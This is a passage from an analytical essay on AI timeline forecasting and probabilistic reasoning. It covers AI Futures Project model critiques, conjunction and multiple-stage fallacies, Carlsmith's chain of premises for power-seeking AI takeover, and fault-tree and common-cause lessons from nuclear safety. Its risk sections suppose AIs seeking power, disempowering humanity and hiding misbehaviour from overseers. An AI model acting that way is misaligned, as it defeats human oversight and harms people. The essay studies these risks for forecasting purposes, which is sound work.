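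The team accepted the algebra but not the conclusion. They think doublings get easier because the AIs get more capable, so an AI with a horizon of nanoseconds should start with a much longer doubling time. On this view, a modeller who lowers the horizon should also move the whole curve to a later date. This answers the objection, but it means that the forecast relies on knowing *t* and *d* at today's horizon. METR's data give a reasonable estimate of *t*, although it depends on how much weight one gives to the recent speed-up. The data give a much weaker estimate of *d*, and the AI Futures Project wrote that the apparent upward bend so far is little evidence compared with its theoretical arguments.

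It makes two such arguments. The first is that an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, since METR measures tasks by how long people take. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve must bend upwards. METR's paper on time horizons made the same argument. On the team's definition, an AI with an infinite horizon only has to do whatever people can do. Some people find the idea strange because they think of the horizon as a measure of difficulty, and some tasks will always be too difficult.

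The second argument is that long tasks call for planning, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one project to another. An AI that learned them would therefore improve on many long tasks at once. Very short tasks, by contrast, mostly call for specialised knowledge, which has to be learned piece by piece.

The first argument gives strong support for where the curve ends up, but it doesn't show when the bend begins. The team considers it conceivable but unlikely that growth stays close to exponential through every horizon that matters for replacing coders and shoots up only later. The second argument does address timing, but it rests mostly on intuition. Lifland estimated how hard various doublings would be before checking what his answers would imply. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave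 a *d* of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave about 0.7. Because 0.7 fitted past data badly and seemed too aggressive next to other trends, the team settled on a median of 0.92. One of the most influential numbers in the model is thus largely based on one forecaster's sense of how the difficulty of projects grows, which he says isn't strong evidence.

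titotal was clearly right about some other things. A bug in the code made AIs speed up research too much on the way from today's models to the superhuman coder, and fixing it moved the median date for that milestone back by nine months. The team paid titotal $500, and paid the same to another critic, Peter Johnson. Together with a few fixes of the team's own, their corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

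Some of the most influential assumptions weren't parameters. Using median values in each, the earlier model gave a date of January 2027 and the AI Futures Model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes only about one of those five years to new parameter estimates. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for another year, and the need for chips to run experiments accounts for a third. About two years come from expecting less help from AIs before they fully automate coding, partly because the earlier model had assumed, without anyone noticing, that software progress never gets harder. Adjusting the model's inputs one at a time could not have revealed that assumption.

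### A model without time horizons

Kwa responded to the 21-year swing by building a model with 8 parameters and no time horizons. He thinks nobody can define a horizon of several years well enough to settle how fast doublings get easier.

His model follows *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AIs can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People do only the remaining tasks, which multiplies their labour on each by 1 / (1 − *f*), or 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Research depends on this multiplied labour and on computing power, with diminishing returns to each.

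Kwa deliberately made three assumptions that push the date later. He assumed that time horizons don't grow superexponentially, that AIs approach full automation without ever reaching it, and that no amount of work on the automated tasks can make up for slowness at the rest (Amdahl's law). He started with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. The median date for 99% automation was still 2032.

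Kwa also found that the most important inputs were β and the amount of progress needed to get from 50% to 73% automation. The progress needed pushes the median date into 2036 on its own only if AIs have to become more than 37 times as efficient to make that step, and a high β of 0.9 alone moves it only to 2034. Kwa concludes that both would have to be high for a date after 2036. On this evidence, superexponential growth is a keystone for Automated Coder arriving by 2028, but not for the broader claim that AIs will do nearly all AI research by the middle of the 2030s. Exponential growth makes Automated Coder arrive much later than 2028 unless the recent fast doubling continues.

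Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler model, and he describes its parameter values as educated guesses drawn from other models and from asking around. All his simulations used the same forecast of computing power, which grows 2.6 times a year until 2029 and more slowly after that, so his test could not show what would happen if chips ran short sooner. He does say that progress could stop if growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, there are no new breakthroughs, and labs find nothing new worth spending money on. Continued growth in inputs such as computing power and staff remains a keystone assumption in both models.

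Kwa's model also leaves out research taste as a separate skill, so he offers it as a forecast of when AI automates research, not of how fast takeoff would be. His parameters imply that automation alone wouldn't speed up research much. Labour has an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 in his equation. With an exponent of 0.2, automating 99% of research would multiply effective labour by 100 but the pace of research by only 100^0.2, or about 2.5, whereas AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher multiplies the pace by 25. METR's simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, but growth in computing power contributes more to this than growth in labour. Someone could accept Kwa's 2032 date and still reject a one-year takeoff, which depends much more on how quickly AIs acquire taste.

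The AI Futures Project has since come to agree with part of Kwa's view. In mid-2026 it wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and it now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the gain over normal speed doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that engineers now work at 2 times normal speed, that the gain doubles every 5 months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32 times, the full model's median, adds only about 4 months.

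But the date is now sensitive to how much AI helps today, and people disagree about that. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speed-up of about 4 times. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks that is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. If the true figure were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible, the same calculation would give 44 months instead of 21. That range is still much smaller than 2028 to 2049, and better studies of engineers at work could narrow it. It is harder to see what study could measure *d* at horizons of several years before AIs reach them.

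## Does a long chain of plausible steps make a scenario improbable?

A scenario forecast comes true in full only if every event in it happens, so each additional uncertain event makes the whole scenario less likely. Some critics of AI scenarios therefore give each step a reasonable-looking probability, multiply, and get a number close to zero. That number can be right for the exact scenario but far too low for its ending, which might come about in other ways. The critics may also choose the probabilities carelessly, and the usual mistakes make the result too low.

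### How probabilities multiply

The chain rule gives the probability that several events all happen. For three events X, Y and Z,

P(X, Y and Z) = P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | X and Y).

If ten events each have an 80% chance given that the earlier ones happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. For twenty events it is about 1%. Most people would find an 80% step plausible, so a reader who checks the steps one at a time may find nothing to object to in a twenty-step story that is almost certainly false.

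A story can therefore never be more likely than its least likely part, even when the parts strongly support one another, but people often judge as if it could be.

### The conjunction fallacy

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda to 142 students as a bright, outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the more detailed description cannot be more probable, yet 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

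Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to eliminate this error. In one version they described Linda as a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked students which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Doctors made it about patients too. Across five medical problems, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

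Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts by questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so the longer story seemed more than three times as likely. Students made a similar error when they gave a 2.2% probability to a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America, but 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

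Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of the cause and effect occurring together. A lawyer who guesses at a motive, or an analyst who fills in plausible causes, can make a story more convincing but less probable. The leaked memo and the 6–4 vote in AI 2027 may well influence readers in this way.

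The experiments are limited as evidence about scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so the percentages don't show how often people make it in ordinary life. Each forecaster in Istanbul also saw only one version of the question. Those asked only about the suspension may have estimated too low because they hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland. Similarly, someone who becomes more worried about a takeover after reading AI 2027 may be correcting an oversight. They would commit the fallacy if they thought the detailed story more likely than a takeover of any kind.

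Splitting a question into parts reduces errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. They found that 65% of respondents wrongly gave the narrower group a higher figure. That share fell to 31% when respondents first had to estimate the percentage over 55, and to 11% when they estimated numbers of men in a survey of 100 instead of percentages, including the number over 55.

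### Nate Silver's six stages

Splitting a forecast into parts can also go wrong, as it did for Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 he gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass, from an early free-for-all, through the first primaries and the accumulation of delegates, to an "endgame" at the party convention. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

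By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 74% chance of the nomination. Multiplying Silver's 50% estimates for the remaining stages gave 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, that "we basically got the Republican race wrong."

In March 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used this case to describe what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He argued that someone can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities, and that people who do this tend to make three errors.

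- They use unconditional probabilities. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates in the spring, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already survived scrutiny and won early primaries. Even forecasters who know the rule find it hard to change their minds enough about an event that they have only imagined.
- They ignore alternative routes. If an outcome can happen without one of the listed stages, that stage doesn't belong in the product. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates that there was no convention fight, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage as a separate test.
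- They choose middling numbers. People are reluctant to say 97%, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so every extra stage lowers the answer. A sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more stages.

The dialogue *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the third error with numbers. A character supposes that the right probability for some claim is 0.9, and that an opponent splits it into 24 smaller claims that must all be true. If the opponent gives each of them 0.95 and treats them as independent, the product is about 0.29. To get back to 0.9, each would need a probability of about 0.996. Writing 0.996 twenty-four times would look absurdly overconfident and writing 0.95 would look careful, even though only 0.996 gives the right answer.

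Silver's failure is weaker evidence than it looks. Things with a 2% chance do happen, and Yudkowsky allowed that a low estimate in August 2015 might have been reasonable. Comparing Silver's 25% with the market's 74% is also slightly unfair, because Silver's 50% for each later stage had to cover every way Trump might have passed the earlier ones, including narrowly, while traders in March knew how many delegates he had. But a candidate who had passed four stages at even odds would probably be much stronger than Silver had assumed, and a flat 50% for the remaining stages doesn't account for that.

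### What the critics of the fallacy say

The chain rule is a theorem, so Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should reason in this way at all. A commenter on the dialogue jokingly calls the belief that the equation is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", and attributes the real errors to treating optional stages as required and to conditioning badly.

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were all conditional on the earlier steps going well, as he had explained in a footnote. He had considered other routes, such as thawing the body instead of scanning the brain into a computer, and thought them far less likely than his main one. He conceded some ground on middling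 probabilities, since his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure. He later corrected this.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that thinking through the steps guards against the planning fallacy. Businesses use the same method to predict what share of website visitors will buy something, and he thinks it works better than guessing that share directly. In the discussion that followed, someone who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the best forecasters there broke questions into parts all the time.

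This is good evidence that the method can work, but a sales funnel is much easier to forecast than an AI scenario. A shop can measure what share of the people who put something in a basket go on to pay, and that figure is already a conditional probability. No one can measure how often a company that has automated AI research goes on to build superintelligence, so forecasters have to suppose that the research has been automated and judge how likely superintelligence would then be.

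Following Yudkowsky's warning about alternative routes can also make an estimate too high. If an outcome could happen in any of ten independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If a forecaster gives each way 5% because 1% feels too dismissive, the answer becomes 40%. Adding routes raises an estimate just as adding stages lowers it, but people seldom write down the probabilities of the routes, so the error is harder to catch. The calculation is also wrong if all ten routes depend on the same premise, because they are then not independent and will tend to fail together.

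### Carlsmith's chain and Soares's answer

The best-known chain in the AI literature concerns the risk that AIs seek power and take it from humanity. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand what gaining power would do for them. He divided the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true.

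| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
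| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith anticipated most of the objections. He wrote that it is hard to imagine having already updated on the earlier premises, that adding premises may lower the final probability, and that the conclusion might be true even if some premises are false. He added a percentage point or two for the last problem and called his 5% a lower bound. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He considered this a weak check because he had made his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps. He added that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things must be true for its conclusion to hold.

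The result is very sensitive to the inputs, ranging from about 1% with low estimates for the premises to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five numbers by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75%, 80% becomes 92% and 40% becomes 46%, is enough to double the original estimate to just over 10%. The 80% for incentives already looks low, given how heavily companies are spending on AI agents, although Carlsmith's definition requires more than today's agents can do.

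Nate Soares of MIRI reviewed the report in 2021 in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, agreeing that the risk was at least 5% but arguing that this figure was much too low. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks survival requires a long series of coincidences, though people had taken him to mean that catastrophe does. To survive, technical work on alignment has to succeed, the teams building AI have to work well, and the world has to coordinate, although great success at one might make up for failure at another. In a disjunctive argument like this, any one of several conditions would be enough for the outcome, whereas Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, because all its conditions must hold.

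A forecast can describe the same event by listing the requirements for catastrophe or the requirements for safety. In either list, a single unmet requirement brings the opposite outcome. The choice of list affects the answer when people assign middling probabilities. Giving each of five requirements for safety a 60% chance yields 0.6^5, or about 8%, and so a 92% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith assigned equally moderate probabilities to the requirements for catastrophe and got 5%. Neither figure means much until someone has defended the individual probabilities.

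Soares anticipated the charge that he was committing the fallacy in reverse. He answered that his requirements are correlated, mainly through how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Listing more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks the chance that he is wrong is small, citing the American government's handling of Covid tests and protective equipment. His long list of requirements therefore depends on a keystone assumption. He says he would be wrong if humanity quickly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

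Many arguments combine both forms, as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes. An outcome may need one condition that can come about in several ways and another that can come about in only one. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), for example, several reasons support the claim that AIs able to do science and engineering would soon outperform humans, including speed and mathematical ability, and each is supposed to be enough alone. If that is right, an evaluator should give this step a high probability but still multiply it by the probabilities of the other steps.

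### When saying "conditional" isn't enough

The argument returned after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI destroys or disempowers humanity. He listed five ways to avoid that outcome and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier ones failed: nobody builds superintelligence (10%), ordinary training aligns it (70%), better methods align it (70%), a near miss leads people to shut it down (60%), or it can't defeat humanity (20%). The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

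Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy because he had explicitly conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He added that five controversial steps are a fair reason for doubt, as even a 90% chance of each going badly would leave only a 59% chance of all five doing so. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued that labelling the numbers conditional doesn't ensure that the author has done the conditioning. For example, someone might give humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% seems modest for a year they know nothing about. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of doom within the century. Harms also listed routes to disaster missing from the five stages, including people using an obedient AI to do terrible things, which Bentham's Bulldog had counted separately at 8%.

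The two 70% figures illustrate Harms's point. If ordinary training fails to align superintelligence, alignment is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog now thinks, and better methods are less likely to work. If those methods failed too, the AI might be good at hiding its misbehaviour, which would make a useful near miss less likely. Cutting the third figure from 70% to 50% and the fourth from 60% to 40% raises the risk from 2.6% to about 6.5%. Bentham's Bulldog might have good reasons to keep the original figures, but he would have to justify those figures for a world where the earlier safeguards have already failed.

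*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, compares this to trading. A trader who loses money on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing on Thursday, even if each bet had its own separate reasons. Three losses suggest that market prices reflect something the trader has missed, though they don't show what. Likewise, a sceptic who imagines being wrong about several stages of an AI argument should put more trust in whoever was right about them. The post also reports that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one stage a high probability tended to do so for others, which suggests that general attitudes affect all their answers. But there were few reviewers, and the post warns against putting much weight on the pattern.

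### Questions to ask of a published chain

An evaluator should first ask whether the probabilities are conditional, and on what. Multiplying the unconditional probability of each event gives the wrong answer unless the events are independent, and events in an AI scenario rarely are. People can also drop the condition when they repeat a number, for instance by quoting AI 2027's takeoff probabilities without mentioning that they are conditional on a March 2027 start.

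It also matters whether the conclusion requires each step. In AI 2027, China steals a model, but AIs could take over without the theft. Suppose, for illustration, that the theft has a 50% chance of happening, and that the chance of takeover is 20% with the theft and 15% without it. A critic who treats the theft as a required step gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Including takeover without the theft adds 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%, for a total of 17.5%. The 10% is only the chance that both the theft and the takeover happen.

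It is harder to tell whether the author imagined the conditions. A good sign is that the author explains why the earlier steps happened and takes that explanation into account when estimating later ones. Carlsmith does some of this for his fifth premise. He pictures a world in which AIs have already done a trillion dollars of damage and says that things would look dire, but thinks people could still pull themselves together. An author who gives every step the same 50%, or who defends each number only with today's evidence, probably hasn't imagined the conditions.

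A better test comes later, when the stages that forecasters had to imagine either happen or don't. In the autumn of 2015, with Trump still leading the polls, Silver put his chances at "considerably" below 20%. The rival Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* placed the point at which Trump could be recognised as a serious contender between July 2015 and January 2016. Forecasters who publish a chain can make such failures to update easier to spot by writing down in advance how much each stage, if it happens, should raise their estimate of the next.

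## What changes when many steps depend on the same premise?

Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer however closely the steps of a story are connected, but the forecaster has to imagine a new situation at every step. When several claims depend on the same premise, the forecaster can more easily estimate how likely the premise is, judge the claims once assuming it holds and once assuming it doesn't, and combine the results. This also gives the chance that all the claims fail together, which a single product doesn't give.

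### Five claims and one keystone

In a hypothetical scenario, five claims all depend on one keystone assumption that has a 40% chance of being true. Each claim has a 90% chance of coming true if the assumption holds and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Nothing else connects the claims.

The marginal probability of each claim is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. A reader who took the claims to be independent would put the chance that all five come true at 0.42^5, or about 1.3%. Allowing for the keystone gives very different answers:

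P(all five come true) = 0.4 × 0.9^5 + 0.6 × 0.1^5 = 0.24

P(all five fail) = 0.4 × 0.1^5 + 0.6 × 0.9^5 = 0.35

Complete success is 18 times as likely as it would be if the claims were independent, and complete failure is more than five times as likely, up from 6.6%.

On average, 2.1 claims come true whether the claims are independent or share a keystone assumption. If they are independent, there is a 59% chance that two or three come true, so a reader could reasonably expect the scenario to be about half right. If they share a keystone, that chance is only 8%, and the scenario will probably be mostly right or mostly wrong.

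Early results also become much more informative. If the first claim comes true, the probability of the keystone rises from 40% to 0.36 / 0.42, or 86%, and that of the next claim rises from 0.42 to about 0.79. If the first claim fails, the keystone falls to 7% and the next claim to about 0.16. If the claims were independent, neither result would change the probability of the next claim. One success and one failure cancel out and return the next claim to 0.42. Two successes raise it to 0.89, and further successes add almost nothing because the probability cannot exceed 0.9.

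All this depends on how tightly the claims are tied to the keystone. In every row of the table below, the keystone has a 40% chance of being true and each claim has a marginal probability of 42%.

| Chance of each claim if the keystone holds, and if it fails | All five come true | All five fail | Next claim, after one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% and 42% (independent) | 1.3% | 6.6% | 42% |
| 60% and 30% | 3.3% | 10% | 47% |
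| 75% and 20% | 9.5% | 20% | 59% |
| 90% and 10% | 24% | 35% | 79% |

If claims depend only weakly on a shared premise, it has fairly little effect on whether they fail together, so a critic who finds a shared premise still has to show that the claims depend on it heavily.

It also matters whether a quoted probability assumes that the keystone is true. Someone who takes the keystone for granted might give each claim 90%, multiply, and conclude that the scenario has a 59% chance of coming true in full. A critic who allows for the chance that the keystone is false might give each claim 42%, multiply, and get 1.3%. These answers differ by a factor of 45, even though the two people may agree about everything, including how likely the keystone is. Both are wrong, since their beliefs imply a probability of 24%.

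### Fault trees

Engineers analyse shared dependence with fault trees, diagrams of the ways a system can fail. The analyst starts with an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and traces its possible causes, and their causes, down to basic events that need no further explanation. Logic gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate happens only if all its inputs happen, and the output of an OR gate happens if any of its inputs does.

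For example, a hospital loses its lights if the mains supply and the backup generator both fail, or if the switchboard fails. The fault tree joins the mains and the generator with an AND gate, then joins that result and the switchboard with an OR gate. Suppose that during a storm the mains has a 5% chance of failing, the generator 10% and the switchboard 0.1%, all independently. The chance that the mains and the generator both fail is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, and including the switchboard raises the chance of losing the lights to about 0.6%.

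A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a guide from a company that sells reliability software, defines a minimal cut set as one that would stop being a cut set if any of its events were removed. The hospital has two minimal cut sets. One is the failure of both the mains and the generator, and the other is the failure of the switchboard. The switchboard is a single-point failure, meaning that its failure alone causes the top event.

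The method also works on a scenario. The top event is the failure of the story, defined here as at least three of its five claims failing. In a simplified tree, every claim fails if the keystone is false, and each claim also has a 10% chance of failing because of a problem of its own. This tree has eleven minimal cut sets. One is the keystone being false, which has a probability of 60%. The other ten are the possible sets of three claims that all fail because of their own problems, and each has a probability of 0.1^3, or 0.1%.

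The keystone appears five times in the tree, once under each claim, but it is only one event. An analyst who treated it as five separate events would give each claim a 64% chance of failing and calculate the chance that all five fail as 0.64^5, or 11%. In this simplified tree, the correct probability is 60%.

Birnbaum importance measures how much a basic event matters to the top event:

Importance = P(top event | basic event happens) − P(top event | basic event doesn't happen)

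The chance that at least three claims fail is 100% if the keystone is false and 0.9% if it is true, so the keystone's importance is 0.99. One claim's own problem makes a difference only if the keystone holds and exactly two of the other four claims fail, so its importance is 0.4 × 0.049, or about 0.02. Raising the keystone's probability by ten percentage points would therefore cut the chance that at least three claims fail by about ten points. Cutting the chance of one claim's own problem from 10% to zero would reduce it by only 0.2 points.

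The keystone's importance depends on the choice of top event. If the story fails when any claim is wrong, the keystone has an importance of 0.59 and each claim's own problem has an importance of 0.26. Any of the six can then make the story fail by itself, and the keystone matters most only because it is the least likely to hold. It stands out far more when the top event is the failure of most of the story. A critic who wants to show that AI 2027 won't come true in every detail therefore has little need to look for keystones, because almost any doubtful detail is enough.

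Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how likely a premise is to be false. Suppose the five claims also depend on another premise with a 99% chance of being true, such as that AI companies want to automate their own research. Its Birnbaum importance is 0.40, which is high for a premise that is almost certainly true. Reliabilityweb's *Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analysis Based on Method of Cut Sets*, an introduction for maintenance engineers, also covers Fussell-Vesely importance, which corrects for this. It is the probability, given that the top event has happened, that a minimal cut set containing the basic event has happened. The safe premise scores under 2% and the keystone about 99%. Fussell-Vesely importance therefore reflects both tests for a keystone, that many claims depend on it and that it has a substantial chance of being false.

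In AI 2027, eight of the nine events in the earlier table depend on the assumptions that coding ability leads to research ability and that automated research speeds up progress. If either assumption were wrong, most of the story would fail.

### Pumps that fail together

A fault tree gives the wrong answer if the analyst leaves out a shared cause. If the hospital's mains connection and generator are in the same basement, a flood could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Multiplying 5% by 10% would then badly understate the chance of losing both. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history of nuclear risk assessment, gives the example of two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

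Suppose a cooling system has three pumps, any one of which can do the whole job, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000,000 (0.01^3).

The beta-factor model allows for shared causes with one extra number, β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a common cause. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* describes how to put common causes in a fault tree. The analyst replaces each pump's failure with an OR gate, whose inputs are the pump's own failure and the shared one. If *q* is the chance that a pump fails, the chance that all *n* pumps fail is approximately

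β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)^*n*

With β at 0.1, a tenth of failures are shared. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009^3, which is less than one in a million. The pumps therefore fail together about 1 time in 1,000, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even if only one failure in a hundred is shared, they fail together about 1 time in 10,000. Adding pumps hardly helps, because it shrinks only the second term. With β at 0.1, ten pumps would still fail together about 1 time in 1,000.

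*Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) was an early attempt to model this problem. The beta-factor model is the crudest of the usual methods. It assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, whereas in reality it might disable two pumps out of four (PTC, *Beta Factor Model*). More elaborate models have extra parameters for such partial failures. The five-claim example is less extreme in this respect, because each claim still has a 10% chance of coming true if the keystone is false. But its claims share far more of their failures than the pumps do, because over nine-tenths of a claim's chance of failing comes from the possibility that the keystone is false.

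Shared causes also remove much of the warning that operators would otherwise get. If pump failures were independent, two particular pumps would fail together about a hundred times for every time all three did, so engineers would have many near misses to learn from. If a tenth of failures are shared, there is a 93% chance that the third pump has also failed when the first two have.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Browns Ferry

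The nuclear industry was slow to learn about shared causes. In 1953, a statistician at General Electric, which ran the American government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed estimating the probability of each event in a chain leading to disaster and combining the results. Bartel recounts that the company gave up on producing realistic figures after eight months. Its staff had trouble imagining all the routes to failure, and none of the statisticians or engineers knew both the reactors and the statistics.

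In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, hired a firm to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. The estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in 10 quadrillion. At the lowest figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having such an accident. The commission recognised that the firm had trouble estimating common-cause accidents and decided not to publish the work.

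The next attempt, the Reactor Safety Study, was much better. Led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen and the AEC's Saul Levine, it took more than 50 people about three years and ended in October 1975. It used fault trees, which the industry had borrowed from missile engineering, together with event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first failure. Rasmussen's team knew that a common cause could make several components fail, and it argued that analysts should treat every component's chance of failure as partly independent and partly shared.

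In practice, the team did this only for accident sequences that it had already chosen for other reasons. In their independent review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) objected that a common cause could also set off sequences that the team had dismissed as too unlikely. An analyst who discards improbable combinations before looking for shared causes may discard the combinations that a shared cause makes probable.

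An accident had already shown how this could happen. On 22 March 1975, between the study's draft and its final version, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. The candle they were using to check for air leaks set fire to the temporary seal. The fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Lochbaum (2016) writes in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and most of another's. The plant had backup systems, but their cables ran through the same places.

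The most dangerous moment came after five and a half hours, when the last four of the reactor's eleven pressure relief valves stopped working. Without them, the operators couldn't keep the pressure low, and the only pump still supplying water was a small one meant for another purpose. Rasmussen's team later estimated the probability that these valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor was boiling off its water faster. The team assumed the valves failed at random, with an average life of five and a half hours, and got 63%.

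Lewis and colleagues rejected this calculation because the failure wasn't random. All four valves were operated by compressed air from the same tank, which repeated use had emptied, so they weren't separate backups against this failure. The review compared the calculation to watching a car travel 250 miles on a full tank of petrol and concluding that it has about one chance in seven of travelling 500 miles on the next.

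Lewis and colleagues found that the plant had broken a rule requiring it to keep the cables of backup systems apart. So an analyst who trusted the design documents would have believed that the systems were independent. The staff saved the reactor by improvising and repairing the valves in time. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered plants to separate or heavily insulate the cables of main and backup systems. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*, NRC inspectors found about two decades later that many reactors still didn't comply.

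Lewis and colleagues called the study's treatment of common causes "inadequate" and were certain it had understated the uncertainty in its results. But they could not tell whether its estimate of the chance of a meltdown was too high or too low. They thought neglecting common causes had pushed the estimate down, while cautious regulatory assumptions and a failure to credit people's ability to adapt had pushed it up. They also praised fault trees and wanted the NRC to use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's confident executive summary.

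Two months later, the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The backup pumps had failed after an unauthorised maintenance procedure, much like the pair of badly maintained pumps in Bartel's example. But the study had identified small leaks of cooling water as an important danger, and a small leak through a valve that stuck open led to the meltdown. An industry reply to the review, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic. Forty years after the study, Robert Budnitz, a member of Lewis's group, said its accident frequencies were "more or less right".

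The better-supported complaint was therefore that the study's range of uncertainty was too narrow. Its neglect of shared causes didn't prove that it was wildly optimistic overall. Likewise, in the five-claim example, the keystone raises the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 1.1 to 2.1 but leaves the average number of claims that come true at 2.1. Someone who overlooks the keystone can be right about the average and still be much too confident that the actual number will be close to it.

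### Series systems and redundant systems

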